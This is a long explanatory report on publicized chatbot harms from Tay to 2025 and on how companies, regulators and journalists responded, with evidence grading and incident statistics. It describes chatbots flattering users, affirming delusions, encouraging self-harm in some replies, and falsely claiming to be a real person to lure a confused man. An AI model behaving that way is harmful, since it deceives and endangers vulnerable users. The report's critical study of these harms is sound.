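# How companies, regulators and the public responded to publicized chatbot harms

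## What counts as a publicized chatbot harm, and the main incidents

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Since 2016, reporters, families, researchers and the companies have described cases in which a chatbot's replies preceded or accompanied harm, including a teenager's suicide, worsening delusions, sexual conversations with a child, a false accusation against a real person, and a series of racist posts. Some of these cases ended with an apology or a new setting in the app, and others with a fine, a ban or a new law. Comparing the responses first requires explaining the software, defining harm and assessing the evidence.

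### From scripts to companions

The oldest chatbots follow a script. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* traces them back to ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced in 1966. ELIZA picked a keyword out of the user's sentence and used it in a prompt. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble with their mother and gets the reply "tell me more about your mother". Users found ELIZA comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum. Later scripted bots follow decision trees of if–then rules. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* explains that designers keep control of what these bots say, but that the bots handle ambiguous or unusual messages badly and often fall back on generic phrases of comfort.

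A large language model, by contrast, learns patterns from an enormous body of text and composes each reply afresh. Developers can influence its replies through training and filters, but nobody at the company reads a reply before the user does. ChatGPT, the assistant that OpenAI released in November 2022, made the technology familiar and reached 100 million users within two months. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general assistants, meant for all kinds of tasks, including homework, code and recipes.

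A companion chatbot is one built or used to simulate a continuing personal relationship. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* statute (2025) covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across many interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and some voice assistants. The statute's definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it, so it could plausibly cover a general assistant with a warm manner and a memory. The way people use chatbots also makes companion chatbots harder to distinguish from general assistants. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to language models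 for mental health. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, has observed that chatbots designed to talk like a friend or confidant may lead users, especially children and teenagers, to trust them.

### Why long, agreeable conversations can go wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or at risk. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for different measures. Some count how often a model agrees with false claims, while others count how often it approves of what a user did in a quarrel.

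Training is part of the cause. Developers have a model write answers, score those answers, and adjust the model toward whatever scores well. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI based the scores partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its changes had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. People tend to like being agreed with, so training on their ratings made the model more likely to agree with them.

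People like chatbots that side with them, even when it does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, using either a version built to side with them or one that was not. Those given the version that sided with them were surer afterward that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends, by about half a point. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The live experiment concerned fairly low-stakes conflicts, though, so it gives little indication of how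 strong the effect would be in someone in crisis.

Role-play adds to this. A companion chatbot plays a character, and if the user writes as a lover or a prophet, the reply that best fits the scene accepts the premise. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) takes its title from a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce one delusion. The user voices a belief, the chatbot affirms it with an air of outside authority, and the belief grows. (The paper makes no strong claim that a chatbot believes anything.)

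*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations ran more than twice as long after romantic messages. Users voiced suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, so the percentages describe bad cases, not ordinary use. The logs also don't show whether romance prolongs conversations or long conversations turn romantic.

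Many products have a memory feature that stores notes about a user and feeds them into later chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) collected two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and found that stored profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Conversation length alone may matter less than expected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of purely analytical conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by an average of 1.45 percentage points, while a user profile raised it in all 14 models tested, by 0.3 to 21 points. The study tested only one length. Long conversations full of personal distress are different. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly offer a suicide hotline at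 first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards, which are product features meant to prevent harm, such as crisis messages, age checks and parental controls.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed passages from the real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions, had a model write the next reply, and had a second model grade it. When the first model was shown 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Newer models were not reliably better. Among OpenAI's models, delusional content rose from 32.3% of replies with GPT-4 Turbo to roughly 50% with the newer GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. Every model tested showed some of the harmful behaviours it was graded on. The grading is imperfect and matched human judgment about 78% of the time in an earlier check.

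### What counts as an incident

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives general definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under these definitions, an event is an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. Psychological injury counts as harm to health, while hate speech and damage to a person's reputation count as breaches of rights.

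A chatbot harm incident, as the term is used here, is a reported event in which someone links what a chatbot said to harm to an identifiable person or group. That is narrower than the OECD's definition, since it leaves out leaked data and students' cheating. It is also looser, because a link is less than a cause. The publicized cases fall into six kinds, and one case can belong to several:

- Encouragement of self-harm: replies that urge, approve of or assist suicide or self-injury.
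- Manipulation and delusion: replies that play on a user's feelings or confirm false beliefs, including beliefs that point toward violence.
- Sexual or abusive content to minors.
- Defamation: false statements that damage a real person's reputation.
- Hateful output: abuse aimed at people for their race, religion, sex, disability or similar traits.
- Dangerous advice: guidance that would injure someone who followed it, such as starvation diets or stopping prescribed medication.

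### How good the evidence is

The three grades of evidence below concern only whether a chatbot wrote certain words. It is much harder to establish whether those words caused a death or a breakdown.

An incident is *admitted* when the organization behind the chatbot has publicly accepted that the chatbot produced the output, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. It is *shown in transcripts* when outsiders have examined chat logs, screenshots or recorded tests that contain the output. Transcripts can mislead because a user may publish only part of a conversation or may have steered the chatbot toward its worst line. An incident is *alleged* when it rests on a complaint, usually a lawsuit or a filing with a regulator, but sometimes public complaints from users. One example is the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after extensive exchanges with ChatGPT.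 *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) covers the lawsuit and OpenAI's reply. A complaint may quote a chat log at length, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose which parts to quote. A settlement does not change an incident's grade, because it ends the lawsuit without a court deciding who was right.

Catalogues of incidents sometimes present allegations as findings, or real events as tests. The entry *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* in the OECD's incident monitor carries an AI-generated label calling the chatbots' role in two deaths "direct and pivotal", although several of the news reports listed under it describe a mother's accusation. The OECD notes that monitor entries are not its official views. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a useful and openly polemical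 list, describes a Replika conversation about killing the Queen as a stress test, but the BBC headline it cites is about a real man who wanted to kill her.

In this report, "stronger action" means a response that binds the company or removes the product: a ban, a binding order, a penalty, a court judgment, a new law or a lasting withdrawal. It does not include apologies or safeguards that a company adds voluntarily.

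### The main incidents, 2016 to 2025

The table lists 22 cases. Each involves a named product, has at least one account in English, and rests on evidence that fits one of the three grades. Where many cases of a kind were available, the table includes the most widely reported. The Psychiatric Times list and the AI Incident Database's *Chatbots* page, which collects press reports, each supply several rows. The first row draws on *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), which recorded what Tay posted on Twitter and when. Dates give the month a case became public, except for Luda, where the date is the month the AI Incident Database gives for the incident.

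| Date | Product and case | Kind of harm | Grade | What the grade rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay (Microsoft) | Hateful output | Admitted | Public posts and company statement; Ingram |
| December 2020 | Luda (Scatter Lab) | Hateful output | Transcripts | Screenshots; AI Incident Database |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Hateful output | Admitted | Company statement |
| February 2023 | Replika, underage users | Sexual content to minors | Alleged | Complaints of missing protection; AI Incident Database |
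| February 2023 | Bing's "Sydney" (Microsoft) | Manipulation | Transcripts | Reporter's own conversation; Psychiatric Times |
| March 2023 | Chai, Belgian user | Self-harm | Transcripts | Chat logs seen by the press |
| May 2023 | Tessa (National Eating Disorders Association) | Dangerous advice | Admitted | Operator's statement |
| June 2023 | ChatGPT, Mark Walters | Defamation | Alleged | His lawsuit |
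| October 2023 | Replika, plot against the Queen | Delusion, violence | Transcripts | Messages in a criminal case; Psychiatric Times |
| October 2024 | Character.AI, Sewell Setzer III | Self-harm; sexual content to minors | Alleged | Mother's lawsuit; Psychiatric Times |
| November 2024 | Character.AI, grooming characters | Sexual content to minors | Transcripts | Journalists' tests; Psychiatric Times |
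| November 2024 | Character.AI, pro-anorexia characters | Dangerous advice | Transcripts | Journalists' tests; Psychiatric Times |
| November 2024 | Gemini (Google), student told to die | Self-harm | Transcripts | Published message; Psychiatric Times |
| December 2024 | Character.AI, further families | Self-harm; sexual content to minors | Alleged | Federal lawsuit; Psychiatric Times |
| March 2025 | ChatGPT, Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Defamation | Alleged | Filing with Norway's data protection authority |
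| April 2025 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o update | Manipulation and delusion | Admitted | Company statement; OpenAI |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT, "simulated reality" user | Delusion | Transcripts | Conversation reported in the press; Psychiatric Times |
| July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Hateful output | Admitted | Public posts and company apology |
| August 2025 | "Big sis Billie" (Meta) | Manipulation | Transcripts | Messages reported after a user's fatal fall; AI Incident Database |
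| August 2025 | ChatGPT, Adam Raine | Self-harm | Alleged | Parents' lawsuit; Edwards |
| August 2025 | Meta AI on Instagram | Self-harm | Transcripts | Tests on teen accounts; AI Incident Database |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT, seven lawsuits | Self-harm; delusion | Alleged | Court complaints; Moore and colleagues |

A few rows are borderline cases. The two sets of Character.AI characters and the Instagram case come from tests, so in the OECD's terms they are closer to hazards. The GPT-4o update affected users in general, with no known individual victim.

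Most of the selected cases come from the English-speaking world, especially the United States. Only five arose outside the United States: Luda in South Korea, the Chai case in Belgium, Holmen's in Norway, and the two Replika cases in Italy and Britain. This probably reflects where English-language reporters look and how easily American families can file public lawsuits, more than where chatbots do harm. The research has a similar bias, since Moore and colleagues left logs in other languages out of their 19. The selection also misses harms that nobody took to a newspaper, a court or a regulator. The grades differ by type of harm, with all five admissions concerning what a chatbot wrote or how it behaved, and every death in the table falling under transcripts or allegations.

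## How the press brings cases to light, and what the counts show

Tay and Grok posted abusive messages publicly, but most chatbot conversations are private. Outsiders learn of a harmful one only if someone who has the text decides to show it. Incident counts therefore include only the conversations that someone found, kept and chose to publicize.

### From a private chat to a public case

Usually, a user or relative finds the conversation, a reporter or lawyer publishes it, other outlets repeat the story, and then officials react. The sequence varies. In the Bing case of February 2023, the reporter was also the user, and in the Setzer and Raine cases, the families made their allegations through lawsuits.

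The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, the man in the "Big sis Billie" case, went through every step. Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently been getting confused. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed his last days for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. On the evening of March 25, 2025, Wongbandue left with a suitcase to catch a train to New York, where he believed a woman was expecting him. He fell near a university parking lot on the way and died three days later.

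His family looked through his phone the day after the fall. They found nothing in his calls and texts, then opened Facebook Messenger and saw romantic messages from Big sis Billie, a chatbot persona that Meta had created. His daughter had to explain to his wife that Billie was an AI. The family gave Reuters the transcript to warn other people.

Horwitz then obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, interviewed people who had worked on them, and questioned the company, all steps that a family can't easily take. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried the chatbots and found that they still proposed meeting in person. Reuters published the story on August 14, almost 20 weeks after Wongbandue died.

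The case could easily have stayed unknown. The death certificate lists the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck, which doesn't suggest that a chatbot was involved. If the family had been unable to open the phone, or had preferred privacy, the death would have looked like the result of an old man's fall.

### What followed the Meta reports

On the same day, Reuters published a second report, about Meta's rules for its chatbots, which Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules ran to more than 200 pages and set out what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe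 a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples involving children erroneous and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them but before publication. Meta kept the provisions on false information and on romantic role-play with adults, and declined to provide the updated document.

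The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Reuters later reported written evidence that Meta had permitted this, which made it much harder to blame the behavior on a stray output or a manipulative user.

Officials reacted within a day. On August 15 Senator Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired and demanded every version of the rules by September 19 (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Brazilian authorities acted on a related problem the same day, giving Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with child-like personas, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In an August 19 letter, Senator Schatz's office (2025) cited the Reuters report and complained that it was unclear what Meta's revisions covered.

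On August 25, a group of 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, warned chatbot companies in a letter that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, as 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* reported. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) presents the letter as a response to the Meta revelations, although it went to the makers of most well-known chatbots.

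Meta made further changes on August 29, training its systems to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm with them and temporarily limiting teenagers' access to some AI characters (Reuters, 2025). The Reuters investigation was probably not the only cause. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* notes that The Washington Post had also just reported that Meta's chatbots coached teen accounts on suicide.

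The effects continued for months. After a Senate hearing in September, Senator Hawley extended his demand for documents to other companies (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In October, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would let parents switch off their children's one-on-one chats with AI characters, starting in early 2026. Parents would also get "insights" into the topics discussed, but not the full chats.

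In January 2026 Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). The pause also covered users who said they were adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. It was to last until a new version was ready, and teenagers kept access to the main Meta AI assistant. In May, Axios' *Who won the 2026 Pulitzer awards for journalism* (2026) listed Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters as winners of the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting.

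The two news stories prompted many responses, but most were letters, demands for documents or voluntary changes, and almost all concerned children. Hawley's letter doesn't mention Wongbandue, who was 76, and every change Meta announced applied only to minors.

Details also changed as the story spread. Meta's rules let a chatbot call a child's form a work of art and, in a separate example, praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Hawley's letter combined these into one remark about an eight-year-old, and The Decoder's *Meta's leaked chatbot rules align with the company's push* (2025) also applied the first phrase to an eight-year-old. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that Meta revised the rules after the Reuters report made them public, but Meta had revised them earlier, after Reuters asked about them. The "44 states" in Tennessee's headline were 42 states and two territories,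 according to MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025). These errors are small, and the rules were bad even when reported accurately. But later accounts often rely on the retellings, as do some of the databases researchers use to count incidents.

### What usually happens after an incident

Meta's case was unusually prominent. Three studies from 2025 examined larger collections of incidents to see what normally follows. Two of them cover all kinds of AI, including facial recognition and self-driving cars, so their percentages are only a rough guide to chatbots.

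*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to tag official responses, meaning public statements from the organization allegedly responsible. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but the researchers read these and found that 97% didn't fit the definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, and others quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator. Stone's replies to Reuters would fall into that last group.

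Only five reports were official statements that an organization had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but its 97% figure matches five out of 163.) All five said the organization intended to learn, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently. The database seldom contains a company's own account, but this doesn't show that companies stayed silent, because editors may never have looked for a statement or may have tagged it wrongly.

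Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a looser definition and got a very different result. They took 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a similar volunteer-run repository, and used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to identify what followed each one. They counted any public statement by the party responsible, including denials and justifications, and found one in about half of the incidents.

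| What followed | Incidents (of 1,060) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.04% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.68% |
| Start of legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.42% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.75% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.45% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.13% |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4.43% |

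The categories are broader than their names suggest. An "investigation" could be a journalist's exposé or a company's internal review. Regulators and other government bodies investigated in 220 incidents, about a fifth of the total, while the media investigated in 77. "Legal action" means that someone filed a case, and few cases were resolved during the study. "Law or policy" includes companies' own policies. The model's labels for these actions agreed with human coders' labels 87% of the time, so the counts for the smallest categories are the least certain.

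Xiao and colleagues also found that regulators imposed nearly all the penalties, in 101 of the 114 incidents, and that journalism rarely led to accountability by itself. After ProPublica investigated software for predicting violence at Rikers Island, a New York jail, the system stayed in use. In South Korea, by contrast, a journalist's reports on deepfake pornography in schools led to a public outcry, a government investigation and eventually a new law. The Meta case fits this pattern because Reuters supplied the evidence but had no power to compel action.

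The third study, *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers only text chatbots and similar systems. It reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which a substantial part of the conversation was public. The organization running the chatbot made no operational change in 69% of cases, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. Tay, Luda and Tessa were among those that went offline. Damage to reputation was the main harm to the organization in 87% of cases.

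Twelve percent of 68 is about eight chatbots, so one or two more cases would change the figure noticeably. The selection also favors embarrassing conversations that people wanted to share, including ones where customers talked a company's chatbot into absurd promises. A company that quietly fixed a fault would probably appear under "no change". The authors work at Giskard AI, which sells tests for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

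### Why counts of the same harm disagree

These percentages depend on what someone decides to count as one incident. The OECD's monitor lists Wongbandue's death under *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025). When Reuters won its Pulitzer, the monitor added another entry, *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026), which also mentions a fatality. Counting entries by date would give one incident in August 2025 and a second in May 2026, although the death happened in March 2025.

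The number of articles per incident isn't a good measure of attention either. One prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles once new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how much this matters for self-harm. They asked how many conversations there were each year in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They then tried to answer with several sources. For 2025 the results were:

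| Method | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| OECD entries, without duplicates and general stories | 4 instances of harm, in 3 cases |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor, before cleaning | 77 |
| Instances of harm described in the 12 database entries | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Conversations estimated from usage data | about 4 million |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of a million, partly because one database entry can describe a single death or a whole population. Of the 12 entries, six were about individuals, three were about safety tests and three were general stories. Two of the general stories, one about OpenAI's statistics on suicidal users and one about harmful chatbot personas, account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025. The databases also mostly record conversations that ended in injury or a lawsuit, whereas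 the 4 million are conversations with an inadequate reply, whatever happened afterward.

The estimate of 4 million rests on uncertain assumptions. The researchers took OpenAI's figure for how many ChatGPT users discuss suicide and applied it to all chatbots. They assumed 243 million weekly US users by December 2025, which probably double-counts people who use several chatbots. They took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests of "challenging" conversations. Chatbots may well do better in ordinary ones, which would make the estimate too high.

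The researchers' estimates suggest that raw entries in the OECD monitor overstate how fast the problem grew. Entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, while bad conversations rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million. All conversations of this kind tripled from an estimated 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers have only medium confidence in this conclusion and put its probability at 58.6% using their own model.

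### How many deaths to expect anyway

Even a perfect list of users who died by suicide would not show how many deaths chatbots had caused. Suicide is common enough, and ChatGPT popular enough, that many users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

A rough calculation gives the scale. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025, some 18% of them in the United States. That makes 153 million Americans. Suppose that they die by suicide at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the recent rate for the whole US population. Then:

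153,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 21,400 deaths a year, or about 410 a week.

ChatGPT had fewer users earlier in 2025. Using the midpoint between January's 300 million and December's 850 million gives about 14,500 deaths for the year. Users may also differ from the general population, since many are teenagers, whose suicide rate is lower than adults'. Half the assumed rate would still give more than 10,000 deaths at December's user numbers.

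Some of these people would have talked to ChatGPT about suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million users, that is nearly 1.3 million people a week, about 230,000 of them in the United States. The company cautioned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare, and that small differences in method can change the estimate a lot. The figure also leaves out people who hide their intentions.

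If suicidal users were no more likely than others to bring up suicide, 0.15% of the 21,400 people, or about 32 a year, would have had such a conversation in the week they died. They are surely much more likely to bring it up. If one in ten did, there would be more than 2,000 such conversations a year in the United States alone, even if the chatbot had caused none of the deaths. A transcript is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot caused a death.

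This does not show that chatbots are harmless, however. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, there would be about 214 extra deaths a year in the United States, far more than in all the main incidents combined. Yet the yearly number of suicides among users would typically vary by about 150 in either direction by chance, and nobody knows the underlying rate precisely enough to notice the increase. A 1% reduction in suicides due to a chatbot would be just as hard to detect. The harm could therefore be much smaller or much larger than the few publicized deaths suggest.

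### What a transcript adds

A transcript can link a conversation to an event in ways that a count of cases can't. Many confused elderly people leave home and fall, but Wongbandue was heading to an apartment that existed only in his chat. Big sis Billie had given him a street address in New York and a door code. This is strong evidence that the conversation led to the trip, but weaker evidence that it led to the fall, since he was hurrying in the dark and was already in poor health.

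The order of the messages also matters. Horwitz describes the whole exchange, which runs to about a thousand words. Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. He addressed the chatbot as his sister and was the first to mention a visit, suggesting that she come to see him. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot said its feelings were more than sisterly, and he replied that they should wait and meet first. It offered to come to New Jersey that weekend, but he said he would go to New York instead. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it answered "I'm REAL". When he asked where it lived, it gave him the address.

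The idea of meeting came partly from the man, but he never asked for a romance, and the false assurance came entirely from the chatbot. A database entry that says a chatbot "lured" a man to his death leaves out that distinction, along with the warning in the chat. A line at the top stated that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The persona's name had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, and "AI" in smaller letters underneath.

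The reporter's later chats made it unlikely that the earlier transcript was a freak result. Big sis Billie again suggested a date, this time at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. The internal rules helped explain why, since they contained no restriction on chatbots telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them.

In a suicide case, a transcript can show whether the user disclosed a plan, whether the chatbot offered help, and whether its replies changed over time, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, allowed for this kind of uncertainty when she told Horwitz that her father would "probably" have been deterred if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. She didn't object to it telling him what he wanted to hear.

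## How companies restricted or withdrew chatbots

Once a harmful conversation is public, the company has to decide whether to leave the chatbot running. News coverage can make its response look like a routine in which the company issues a statement, blames people who misused the chatbot, patches it, restricts it, withdraws it if the criticism continues, and later brings part of it back.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the responses reported in 6,893 news articles about AI incidents of all kinds. It added two categories, withdrawing a system and denying responsibility, to an existing list based on 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. It didn't record how long each response took or what came before it. The seven cases below allow a rough test of the order in which companies respond, but they are famous and may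 not resemble the many cases that nobody wrote about.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a free chatbot, on Twitter on March 23, 2016, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. About 40 million people were already using the company's Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, and Microsoft wanted to see whether a similar chatbot would work in a very different culture. Fortune (2016) noted on launch day that such bots were still research projects and might never become products.

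Within hours of its launch, Tay was repeating racist posts and then writing its own. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours to make "adjustments", according to the BBC's *Tay*. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that on Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay but had missed the weakness that the attackers exploited, and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. Lee's account is fairer than the spokesperson's because, although some users did goad Tay, Microsoft had built it to learn from strangers on Twitter and should have expected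 some of them to be hostile.

Lee said that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. But Microsoft accidentally re-released it during testing a week later, and soon took it down again. In December 2016 Microsoft launched a more restricted successor, Zo, which avoided politics and religion.

### Meta's two experiments

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on August 5, 2022, as a free research demonstration for adults in the United States. Before chatting, users had to confirm that they understood the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it into making them. Within three days, reporters were publishing replies in which the bot repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 election. Meta left the bot running. Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental AI research, said that the offensive replies were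 painful to see but that public demonstrations were important for improving such systems.

Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on November 15, 2022. It took the public demonstration down two days later, after scientists found that the model produced confident nonsense and invented references. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing it". Galactica was barely a chatbot, since it wrote summaries and encyclopedia articles on request. This report doesn't count it among the main incidents because its errors harmed no identifiable person.

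Meta never restored the demonstration but left the model available to download. In 2025, Google similarly removed its Gemma model from a public website but kept it available to developers.

Meta may have kept BlenderBot 3 online but withdrawn Galactica because the two had different purposes. Both were free and drew bad press within days, so neither price nor publicity explains the difference. Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as a way to collect conversations, including bad ones, and had warned users about them. It had promoted Galactica as a help to scientists, who are better off with no assistant than with one that makes up references. Meta never gave this as its reason.

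### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help people avoid eating disorders. On May 29, 2023, days before NEDA was due to close its staffed helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell wrote on Instagram that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, even after she told it she had an eating disorder. A NEDA official publicly called this a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing Maxwell's screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, saying it might have given harmful information, and did not bring it back.

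University researchers had designed Tessa as a scripted bot, which should have made such advice impossible. But Cass, the company that ran the software, had since added a generative AI feature. NEDA said it had never approved the change, while Cass said its contract covered it. NEDA couldn't repair software that it didn't control or, apparently, fully understand, so in practice it could only leave Tessa on or turn it off. Turning it off cost NEDA no sales, but it left people who had relied on the helpline with neither the helpline nor the chatbot.

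### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, Microsoft began letting testers use a new version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Some testers soon shared conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it.

Microsoft responded on February 15 in the first of several posts titled *The new Bing & Edge*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. By saying "provoked," Microsoft put some of the blame on users, but much more gently than it had in Tay's case. It also blamed the model, saying that very long sessions could confuse it.

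The best-known conversation became public the next morning, when Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, described a long exchange in which Sydney told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper also published the transcript. Roose wrote that the exchange had unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep, GeekWire reported that day.

On Friday Microsoft limited testers to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in its post *The new Bing & Edge* that users would have to start a new topic after five turns, which would clear the earlier messages so they couldn't confuse the model. The cap therefore prevented long conversations rather than changing what the chatbot would say in them.

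Microsoft defended its cap on Bing chats by saying that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure understates how many conversations the cap affected, because it leaves out those that ran past five turns but had fewer than 50 messages. Many users evidently wanted those conversations, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. By March 25 the limits were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Microsoft also announced a test of a setting that let users choose more precise or more creative answers (*The new Bing and Edge*).

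The column probably led Microsoft to impose the cap sooner, since the cap came a day later. But the company had identified long sessions as the problem the night before the column appeared.

### The GPT-4o rollback

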